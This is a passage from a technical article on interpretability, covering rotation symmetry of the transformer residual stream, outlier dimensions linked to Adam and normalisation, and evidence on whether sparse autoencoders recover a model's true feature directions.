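Here x is the residual stream vector, W_in is the matrix that reads from it, and W_out is the matrix that writes back to it. The function σ acts separately on each entry of the vector that W_in produces, and each of these entries is a neuron.

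σ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If two neurons receive the input (1, −1), ReLU turns it into (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same input has the coordinates (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Changing W_out can't recover the lost information, because any matrix multiplied by (0, 0) gives zero.

So σ and rotation don't commute, meaning that applying σ and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then applying σ. One can still reorder the neurons or, with ReLU, double a neuron's input and halve its output weights without changing what the network computes. But these changes leave the set of axes the same, so the neuron axes are special by design. This doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents a single concept.

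### Why the residual stream has no special axes by design

The residual stream has no such function acting on its entries, since layers read from it and write to it only through full matrices. Let Q be any rotation. Replace x with Qx, W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. Because QᵀQ = I, the block now computes

QW_out σ(W_inQᵀQx) = QW_out σ(W_in x) = QF(x).

The neurons receive the same inputs as before, and the block's output is a rotated copy of its old output. Adding it to the stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), so the next layer starts from a rotated copy of its old input. Attention also reads and writes through matrices, so the same replacement works there. If we also rotate the starting vectors and the unembedding vectors, every word keeps its probability.

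*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves this for a complete transformer block. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) compares this symmetry to the gauge symmetries of particle physics, which are redundancies in how a theory describes a system. For a stream with 1,280 dimensions, the redundancy has 818,560 free angles, and every choice of them gives the same model.

RMSNorm, which normalises activations between layers, divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. In most models it then multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned scale, which does depend on the axes. However, *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one can absorb these scales into the matrix that multiplies the result. One can then rotate as before.

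LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm singles out that direction. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows how to move the subtraction into neighbouring matrices as well, which converts the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. Any rotation of the activations then leaves the network's output unchanged, provided the weights are adjusted to match.

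### Are single neurons easier to interpret than random directions?

Researchers first studied this question in image classifiers and got opposite answers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the images that most activated a single unit (a neuron in a late layer) and looked for something the images had in common. They then did the same with random directions, which are random weighted sums of the units.

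Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions looked as meaningful as individual units, both in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. In the digit network, for example, one unit responded to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one random direction responded to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the information about meaning is in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units.

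In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored units instead of judging them by eye. They used images in which people had marked the areas showing any of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they took the image areas with the top 0.5% of its activations and compared them with the marked areas for each concept. The score was the area of their overlap divided by the area that at least one of them covered. A unit with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept.

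They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation doesn't lose any information, because a later layer could undo it.

These results are compatible because they come from different measurements. Suppose one unit detects wheels, another detects dogs, and the wheel unit reaches higher values. The ten images that score highest on an equal blend of the two will probably all show wheels, so the blend looks meaningful to someone who inspects only those. But the top 0.5% of its values will come from both wheels and dogs, which lowers its overlap with either concept. People are also good at finding a theme in ten similar pictures, and Szegedy and colleagues didn't measure how clear the themes were.

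The 80% drop is in the number of different concepts that Bau and colleagues matched to units, not in the number of interpretable units. A concept counted once even if many units matched it, and concepts outside their list weren't counted. These limits applied both before and after the rotation, so the drop is still good evidence that AlexNet's own axes are closer to human concepts than random axes are. This is plausible, since AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit separately.

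### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If all rotations of the stream are equivalent, no coordinate should stand out, so Elhage and colleagues asked why these outliers lie along the coordinate axes. In a stream with d dimensions and arbitrary axes, a large feature should contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, or about 3% when d is 1,280.

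The model studied had 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its absolute value exceeded 6 at any point in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, or about 2–5% of its coordinates.

Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis. ICA measures the kurtosis of one direction over many texts, but Elhage and colleagues measured it over the 1,280 entries of a single activation vector and then averaged over many tokens. They argued that the result should be 3 if the axes aren't special:

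1. Without special axes, each feature points in a random direction.
2. One can generate a random direction by drawing every entry from the same Gaussian and rescaling the whole vector.
3. An activation is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so its entries should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3.

A single outlier has a large effect on kurtosis. If 1,279 entries are Gaussian with variance 1 and the remaining entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the coordinates, typically changing each by about 0.56, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

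The real activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3, so the stored axes differ from random ones. The test can't prove that axes are not special, because special axes could also have a kurtosis of 3 if the features themselves had Gaussian values.

Elhage and colleagues then tested LayerNorm, an obvious possible cause, by training a model with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one learned scale for all coordinates. This version gives the same result whichever perpendicular axes are used. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

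Another suspect was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits. A model might therefore do better if it kept large features in separate coordinates. But as already mentioned, rotating the trained model barely changed its test loss. Rounding could still matter during training, so Elhage and colleagues also trained two models with built-in rotations:

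- The shared-rotation model applied one fixed random rotation every time a layer read from the residual stream, and the reverse rotation every time a layer wrote to it.
- The independent-rotations model used a different random rotation for every read and every write.

Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the vectors had heavy tails again after the rotation put them on the axes that the layers use. In exact arithmetic, this model is the original with its residual stream stored on different axes, so only rounding could make the two train differently. The outliers appeared on the layers' axes rather than the storage axes, which is strong evidence against the rounding explanation.

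Activations in the independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, even along each layer's own axes. Outliers therefore seem to arise only when many layers use the same axes. The model still performed normally, so a transformer can learn well without shared axes.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Adam depends on the axes and was the strongest candidate left after they eliminated alternatives, but they didn't claim to have proved that it was the cause.

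### How Adam makes the axes matter

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Adam also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. This makes the steps for weights with small gradients larger than they would be without the division.

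Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves along this line whichever axes we use. Adam's first step is the same size for both weights, so it moves along (1, 1). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient is (2.83, −1.41) and Adam moves along (1, −1), which is the direction (1, 0) on the original axes. Adam's first step on the same problem can therefore differ by 45 degrees depending on which axes the weights are stored in.

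A later experiment compared the optimizers by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. It used Adam for one run and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, whose updates don't depend on the axes, for the other. With Adam, the excess kurtosis rose above 100. With SGD, it stayed at about 0 throughout training, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is the clearest evidence that Adam can cause outliers, but it comes from one very small model.

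Adam also benefits from the network's own axes. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, trained models with Adam operating on randomly rotated weights. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for an image transformer. This is consistent with the good performance of the independent-rotations model, because rotating the residual stream never mixes weights from different layers.

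Adam can work better with axes other than the standard ones, though. GPT-2 learned faster with axes calculated from the gradients, and random rotations among the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm. In the published version of the same paper, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) suggest that Adam's sensitivity to the axes may depend on how close its update matrices are to orthogonal.

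### Do outliers disappear with other optimizers?

Suppose the random starting weights have no preferred orientation, and the architecture and optimizer treat all rotations of the residual stream alike. Then training is no more likely to produce large outlier values along the coordinate axes than along any rotated set of axes. So if we ignore rounding, outliers that regularly lie on the coordinate axes must come from some part of training that works coordinate by coordinate.

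Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out which optimizers treat all rotations of the coordinates alike. Gradient descent does, with or without momentum, and so do two newer optimizers, Muon and Shampoo. Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor don't. A version of Adam that divides every weight's step by the same number also treats them alike, so Adam's dependence on the basis comes from adapting the step size separately for each weight, rather than from adaptive step sizes in general.

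Muon writes the gradient matrix, averaged over recent steps, as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and Σ is a diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries. It then sets the nonzero entries of Σ to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. If a rotation Q changes the averaged gradient to UΣVᵀQ, the update becomes UVᵀQ, so the update rotates with the gradient. More generally, Singh shows that an optimizer that uses only the current gradient G has this property if and only if its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G for some matrix-valued function H. The entries of GGᵀ are dot products between rows of G, which don't change when the rows rotate.

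Singh also tested the optimizers on attention. An attention head computes how much one token should draw on another from the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, which stays the same if both vectors are rotated together. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys. Both received the same data in the same order. With Adam, the two copies diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as copies that differed only by tiny random noise. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. With SGD, the rotated copies stayed as close together as the noisy ones. The experiment shows that Adam's dependence on the axes can change what a transformer computes, though it tested queries and keys rather than the residual stream.

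Adam doesn't fully explain outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) used a kurtosis measure that equals 1 when all coordinates are typically the same size. In a 125-million-parameter model, they replaced AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with SOAP, which runs the same method on axes calculated from the gradients. With the other settings unchanged, kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1. It also fell, to 12.0, when they kept AdamW but used a transformer block without the usual normalisation steps.

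He et al. therefore attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation and optimizers, such as Adam, that scale each weight separately. They found outliers even with a normalisation step that has no learned scales and treats all rotations alike. By the symmetry argument, this step can't select the axes, but it could amplify differences that Adam creates.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, removed the coordinate-wise parts of training one by one. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each:

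| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Average score on 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 |
| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 41.5 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | 361 | 41.0 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, single-scale normalisation and embedding projection | 0.04 | 41.4 |

Switching to Muon alone made little difference, because two other coordinate-wise parts remained. The normalisation steps still had a separate learned scale for each coordinate, and Adam still trained the token embeddings. Park and colleagues replaced the separate scales with a single one, and added a learned matrix after the embeddings that can spread any outliers over many coordinates. With only one of these changes, the excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which was made. With both, it fell to almost zero.

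The learned scales show why the architecture and the training process need separate analysis. After training, one can absorb the scales into the next matrix, so they don't prevent rotating the model. But during training they are separate parameters attached to particular coordinates, so they can make those coordinates special.

The results in the table also suggest that outliers aren't necessary for good performance. Park and colleagues then used their method to train a model on one trillion tokens, and it remained free of outliers.

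The optimizer seems to matter much less when fine-tuning an existing model. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and about the same on two. The optimizer probably matters less here because the axes were already special before fine-tuning began. An optimizer that treats all rotations alike tends neither to create outliers on the axes nor to remove existing ones.

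*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces outliers to particular operations. The paper reports that large values move between coordinates early in training and later settle in a few fixed ones. One source it identifies is softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. The model needs large differences between scores to give a token almost no weight. Another source is SwiGLU, a common replacement for ReLU that multiplies two numbers together, so its output can grow with the square of its input.

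These mechanisms may well explain why a model produces large values, but not why they line up with the residual stream's axes. Softmax compares tokens, not coordinates of the stream, and SwiGLU acts on neurons. Park and colleagues' results support this distinction, because their outlier-free models still had attention sinks. These are tokens of little importance that receive a large share of the attention, and other researchers had proposed them as a cause of outliers.

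### Three senses of "privileged"

Researchers call axes or directions privileged for at least three different reasons, each of which requires a different test.

- Architecture: the network's operations treat some axes differently from others. To test this, check whether one can rotate the activations and adjust the weights so that the network still computes the same function.
- Statistics: activations have a different distribution along some axes. To test this, compare the stored axes with randomly rotated ones.
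- Function: the model's later computation responds more strongly to some directions. To test this, make changes of equal size along many directions and compare the effects on the output.

A direction can be privileged in one sense and not in the others. Neuron axes are privileged by architecture, even if a particular neuron has no effect on the output. The residual stream's coordinates in an Adam-trained model are usually privileged by statistics but not by architecture. If a model's output depends only on x₁ − x₂, the direction (1, −1) is privileged by function, although it isn't one of the axes. Rotating such a model rotates the important direction with it, so a direction can be privileged by function even when the coordinates aren't special.

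None of these implies that a direction has a meaning people would recognise. Bau and colleagues tested that separately by comparing units with human labels.

Outliers are evidence only of statistical privilege. A coordinate that equals 20 for every token of every text would be a clear outlier, but it would contain no information about the text. It could even make unrelated activations look similar. If two vectors share five such coordinates and their other 1,275 entries are independent with variance 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.61.

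Models often fail when engineers store outliers with low precision, but that doesn't prove the outliers matter. With 4 bits, each entry can take only 16 values. If those values must cover a range that includes an outlier of 20, they are almost 3 apart, and about 85% of ordinary entries with variance 1 round to zero. Losing these ordinary entries could damage the model even if the outlier meant nothing.

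Engineers can avoid the problem by rotating the model before they round its numbers. *QuaRot* (2024) does this with large language models, removing the outliers by spreading each one over many coordinates. In exact arithmetic, the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original. But coordinate 512 of the rotated model is a different direction from coordinate 512 of the original, so a name given to the original coordinate doesn't automatically apply to the new one. The name could still apply to the rotated version of the original direction if there was a good reason for it, such as a consistent pattern in the texts that activate the direction or a specific effect of changing it.

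### Is the geometry around the predicted word privileged?

A 2026 analysis of 18 language models uses "privileged" for something other than coordinate axes. The prediction direction there is the unembedding vector of the word the model is about to predict. The analysis removes this direction from the activations for a set of prompts and applies principal component analysis to the rest. The few components with the most variance form one group, the next several form a second, and the thousands of remaining dimensions form a third.

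To find out what the groups do, the analysis applied a random rotation within one group at a time while the model continued a story. The table shows averages for ten models.

| Rotated directions | Token at which the text first changed |
|---|---|
| Most variance | 1.2 |
| Next most variance | 5.6 |
| Highest-variance part of the remainder | 6.5 |
| 12 random directions | 22.9 |

These directions are statistically privileged, but largely because the method selects directions with high variance. The architecture doesn't privilege them, since they depend on the prompts and the predicted word, and they rotate with the model like any others.

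The analysis also reports that the prediction direction is 84–87 degrees from the main variance axes, and interprets this as a sign that most of the variance points away from the prediction. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to any given axis, so the prediction direction is closer to the variance axes than a random direction would typically be.

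The experiment with rotations is evidence of functional privilege, but it doesn't compare changes of equal size. Activations vary most along the high-variance directions, so scrambling those directions probably changes the activations more than scrambling 12 random ones. This can't be the whole story, because the two middle groups in the table had similar effects despite their different variances. A fairer test would match the size of the change. It would also repeat the analysis with another word in place of the predicted one, which the author lists as an open question. Even a positive result would single out a subspace, not individual axes within it. (Anthropic researchers have also described a set of directions associated with words, the J-space, as privileged, and that claim is about function too.)

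The author's account of this work also states, citing Elhage and colleagues, that one can't rotate a trained transformer's activations and weights together, although this should work in theory. Elhage and colleagues found the opposite, and *SliceGPT* and *QuaRot* rely on such rotations. Training with Adam does depend on the axes, so using different axes during training can produce a different model, but rotating a finished model correctly doesn't change what it computes.

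## Do sparse autoencoders find directions that the data fixes?

The residual stream of a trained transformer can be rotated without changing the model's outputs, so its stored coordinates are a poor place to look for meanings. Many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn directions from the activations. An SAE usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions, which independent component analysis doesn't allow.

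An activation can be written as a sum of these directions in many ways, and SAEs are trained to favor sums with few terms. If a model builds each activation from only a few directions, training for sparsity might recover those directions. Otherwise, it may only produce one convenient dictionary out of many.

### What an SAE optimises

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of amounts f, and a decoder, which adds up directions in those amounts to rebuild x:

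f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each entry of f corresponds to one latent. A latent's row in W_enc is its reading direction, and its column in W_dec is its writing direction. The function σ keeps the entries of f at zero or above.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the usual training loss. In its simplest form it is

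‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

averaged over many activations. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, makes large totals costly, and λ sets how costly. The writing directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the amounts smaller and the directions longer. Other designs set a limit instead. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest amounts for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

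Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small. On average, only 35 to 44 latents were active at a time.

### Why sparsity can fix the axes

Suppose a toy model represents two concepts with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An activation is (1, 0) or (0, 1) when only one concept is present, and (1, 1) when both are. The absolute values of the coordinates add up to 1, 1 and 2 on these axes, but to about 1.41 in all three cases on axes rotated by 45 degrees.

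If a share q of the activations contains both concepts, the average total is 1 + q on the original axes and 1.41 on the turned ones. The original axes therefore have the lower penalty when q is below 41%, and no angle in between has a lower penalty than the better of these two pairs. Squared lengths are the same on both pairs, so a method that uses only variances does not favor either pair.

This is close to Thurstone's idea of simple structure, except that Thurstone wanted each test to depend on few factors, whereas an SAE's penalty favours describing each activation with few directions.

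Rotating a sparse autoencoder along with the whole model gives errors of the same size and the same feature activations. The best dictionary therefore rotates with the model and doesn't depend on the axes used to store the activations. But stretching the space changes which errors count as large, so the best dictionary can still depend on how the coordinates are scaled.

A drawback of sparsity is that it can favor more directions than the model has concepts. If the model has two concepts and the dictionary has room for a third direction, adding the blend (1, 1)/√2 lowers the penalty on an activation with both concepts from 2 to 1.41 and leaves the penalty on the other activations at 1.

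### When can sparse methods recover the true directions?

Recovering amounts is easier than recovering directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the classical result that if d directions are known and at most k are active at once, a space with roughly k log(d/k) dimensions can be enough to recover every amount exactly. The directions must have suitable geometry, as many random sets do. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane don't qualify if all three can be active together, because equal amounts of them add up to zero, the same activation as when none is active.

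An SAE also has to learn the directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 theorem by Chen and coauthors that guarantees one SAE variant recovers the true directions if the activations follow a particular statistical model. In the cases Cui and coauthors analysed that year, the best solution to the training objective recovers the true directions only if the amounts are extremely sparse. Recovery is therefore possible in principle, but a proof for one kind of data and one training method applies to a language model only if its activations meet the same conditions.

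There are reasons to doubt several of them:

| Assumption | Reason for doubt in language models |
|---|---|
| Each concept has a single direction | Days of the week and months can form circles in a plane |
| Few directions are active at once | Some of each activation may be dense, since fitted error curves level off above zero as dictionaries grow |
| The concept is complete within one layer | Some latents seem to develop gradually over many layers |
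| The sparsest description is the true one | Concepts can be nested, so that one never occurs without another |

Chanin and coauthors described absorption, a problem that nested concepts cause. Suppose a unit direction w₁ represents "starts with S" and a perpendicular unit direction w₂ represents the word "short". The activation is then w₁ + w₂ for "short" and w₁ for other words that start with S. A dictionary with these two true directions reconstructs "short" with latent values that sum to 2. Another dictionary replaces w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and gives the S latent the reading direction w₁ − w₂, so the S latent is zero on "short" and the sum falls to 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so a sparsity penalty on this sum gives the wrong dictionary the lower loss.

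Chanin and coauthors found absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to other letters, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared if they first removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent. This is strong evidence for one latent on one spelling task, but it doesn't show how common absorption is for other concepts.

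### Tests with known directions

Researchers can check recovery directly by generating synthetic activations from known directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each and counted a direction as recovered if some latent's writing direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it.

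When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. It applies the limit on active latents to a batch of activations instead of to each one.

In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three each recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

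This test was demanding because, with 20 active directions out of 3,200, k log(d/k) is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions, and the theorem's unknown constant could push the requirement higher. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used an easier setup and found that SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly, given enough latents and a penalty that was neither too weak nor too strong. Together, the two experiments suggest that SAEs can recover the true directions under the right conditions, but that good reconstruction is weak evidence that those conditions hold.

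### People see patterns in random directions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true directions, so researchers usually look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and judge whether they have something in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and took one activation vector per sentence from the last layer. For each of 25 coordinates and 33 random directions, two annotators looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in one collection. They also looked at 29 sets of ten random sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or top-scoring.

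| Set of ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 80% |
| Highest along a random direction | 82% |
| Random | 14% |

The patterns also changed with the collection. In Quora questions, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they were about dated historical events, and in novels they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across the four collections, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

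Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction tend to come from a single neighbourhood. Each collection also occupies its own part of the space, so that neighbourhood changes between collections.

The samples are small, but the near-tie between coordinates and random directions isn't surprising. The coordinates are entries of BERT's final activation vector, not neurons inside a feed-forward block, so the architecture gives little reason to expect them to be special. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar tie in image classifiers. Ten top examples may be too weak a test to detect differences between directions, so the experiment doesn't prove that all directions in BERT are equally meaningful.

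### Do automated descriptions do better?

SAEs have too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, one model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description. Another model reads the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions. This test is stricter than looking only at the passages that activate the latent most, because a description scores lower if it also fits passages that don't activate the latent.

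To find out whether high scores require learned directions, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts random:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the writing directions stay random and the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, each writing direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the reading directions stay random.

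The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for its descriptions, almost the same as the 0.90 of a fully trained one. This shows that a writing direction can keep a large random component with little effect on the description score. It doesn't show that random directions are nearly as good as learned ones, because a direction can move well towards a learned target and still have a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, as the rule requires. For example, if the start and the target are perpendicular unit vectors, 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times the target meets the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with the target.

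A latent's description is about when the latent is active, which depends on its reading direction. The soft-frozen SAE learns its reading directions freely. When the reading directions were random instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, so learned reading directions seem easier to describe than random ones.

Other scores show a similar mixture:

| Version | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
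|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns are for different types of SAE. The editing test changes latents to try to change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success on these two goals. An edit that does nothing would score 0.5, since it would fail completely at the first goal and succeed completely at the second. The frozen decoder's improvement over 0.5 is roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's.

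However, in a test of whether a single latent can identify a concept, the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70 and the frozen encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs, which seems right.

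### SAEs on untrained models

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated description scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

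The control suggests that latents from a random network can get good description scores because the network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can then learn a latent for that word, and "the word 'after'" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how many different tokens each latent responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In random models, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. So SAEs on trained models do pick up something that training added, but the description score doesn't measure it.

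Tests with known right answers better distinguish trained models from random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B beat SAEs on a copy with random weights on most tests that use labelled concepts. Part of that advantage comes from the models themselves, since probes on the full activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

Karvonen and coauthors, whose experiment Shi and colleagues review, found a much larger difference in transformers trained on chess games. When they rebuilt the board from the SAE's latents, the score was 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one. A network has to compute the positions of the pieces, whereas words are already visible in the input. Even so, the best SAE left out a good deal. It scored 0.48 on a test of how well single latents matched board properties, while linear probes scored 0.98.

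Makelov and coauthors kept the language model, GPT-2 Small, unchanged and froze the SAE's writing directions at random values. They tested whether changing a few of the SAE's latents could control which person's name the model predicts at the end of a sentence. These SAEs did markedly worse than SAEs with trained directions.

So SAE directions do better than random ones, at least on tests that depend on what the model has computed. The earlier ICA study is consistent with this, since it found that SAE directions are less Gaussian than random ones. But many different dictionaries could do better than a random one.

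### Do reruns give the same directions?

If the data fixes the directions, training an SAE twice on the same activations should give the same dictionary in a different order. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using one feed-forward block of Pythia 160M. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

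They then paired the latents so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible, once using the reading directions and once using the writing directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta.

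A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so even shared latents can point in noticeably different directions. But 0.7 is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, a random direction's best match among 32,768 others would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who had trained only one of the other SAEs might have concluded that the model had no such direction.

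Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the training objective, which has many local optima, so the directions a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its starting point. Browne had the same problem with rotation formulas on Thurstone's box data, but the right answer was known in that case, so the results could be compared with it.

When the directions were independent and equally common, the TopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues found nearly all of them, so any two such SAEs would have found almost the same directions. But TopK SAEs trained on real models differ in most of their latents, so real activations probably don't meet those ideal conditions, or training stops well short of the best solution.

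Leask and colleagues report much better agreement. When they compared SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 Small, 94% of the latents in one SAE had a writing direction with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to a writing direction in the other. They used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agree more when they have fewer latents and when they use an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Leask and colleagues also ignored the reading directions and didn't require one-to-one pairs, though Paulo and Belrose found that requiring such pairs made little difference.

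### Do dictionaries of different sizes agree?

Researchers also have to choose how many latents an SAE has. If larger dictionaries only added directions to those in smaller ones, this choice would only affect how complete the list of directions is.

Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs, which they call stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could add a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure how the reconstruction error changed. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the small SAE lacked. If it rises, the small SAE probably contained that information already, and the sum now counts it twice.

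The SAE with 768 latents was incomplete. Adding a latent from the SAE with 1,536 latents usually reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error if the latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent already there was below 0.7. Adding all such latents lowered the error by almost 10%. One of them represented the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

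The latents above 0.7 mostly increased the error, so Leask and colleagues had to remove similar latents from the small SAE before adding them. Some of the added latents were narrower versions of one old latent, but others resembled several, as if the larger SAE had merged them.

The sparsity penalty can favour merging features into one latent. In Leask and colleagues' example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents could have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two. An SAE with nine could have one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one, which is again the blend (1, 1)/√2. The larger dictionary is sparser, but the six latents describe the model's structure better.

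To look for merged latents in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the writing directions of a first one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

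This shows that many directions in the large dictionary are roughly sums of interpretable directions, but not that those parts are the model's real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it has its own sparsity preference and size. Shi and colleagues add that the experiment decomposed the SAE's weights without testing the model's activations or intervening on them. The model might well use a single Einstein direction that lies near the directions for scientists and Germany because Einstein was a German-born scientist.

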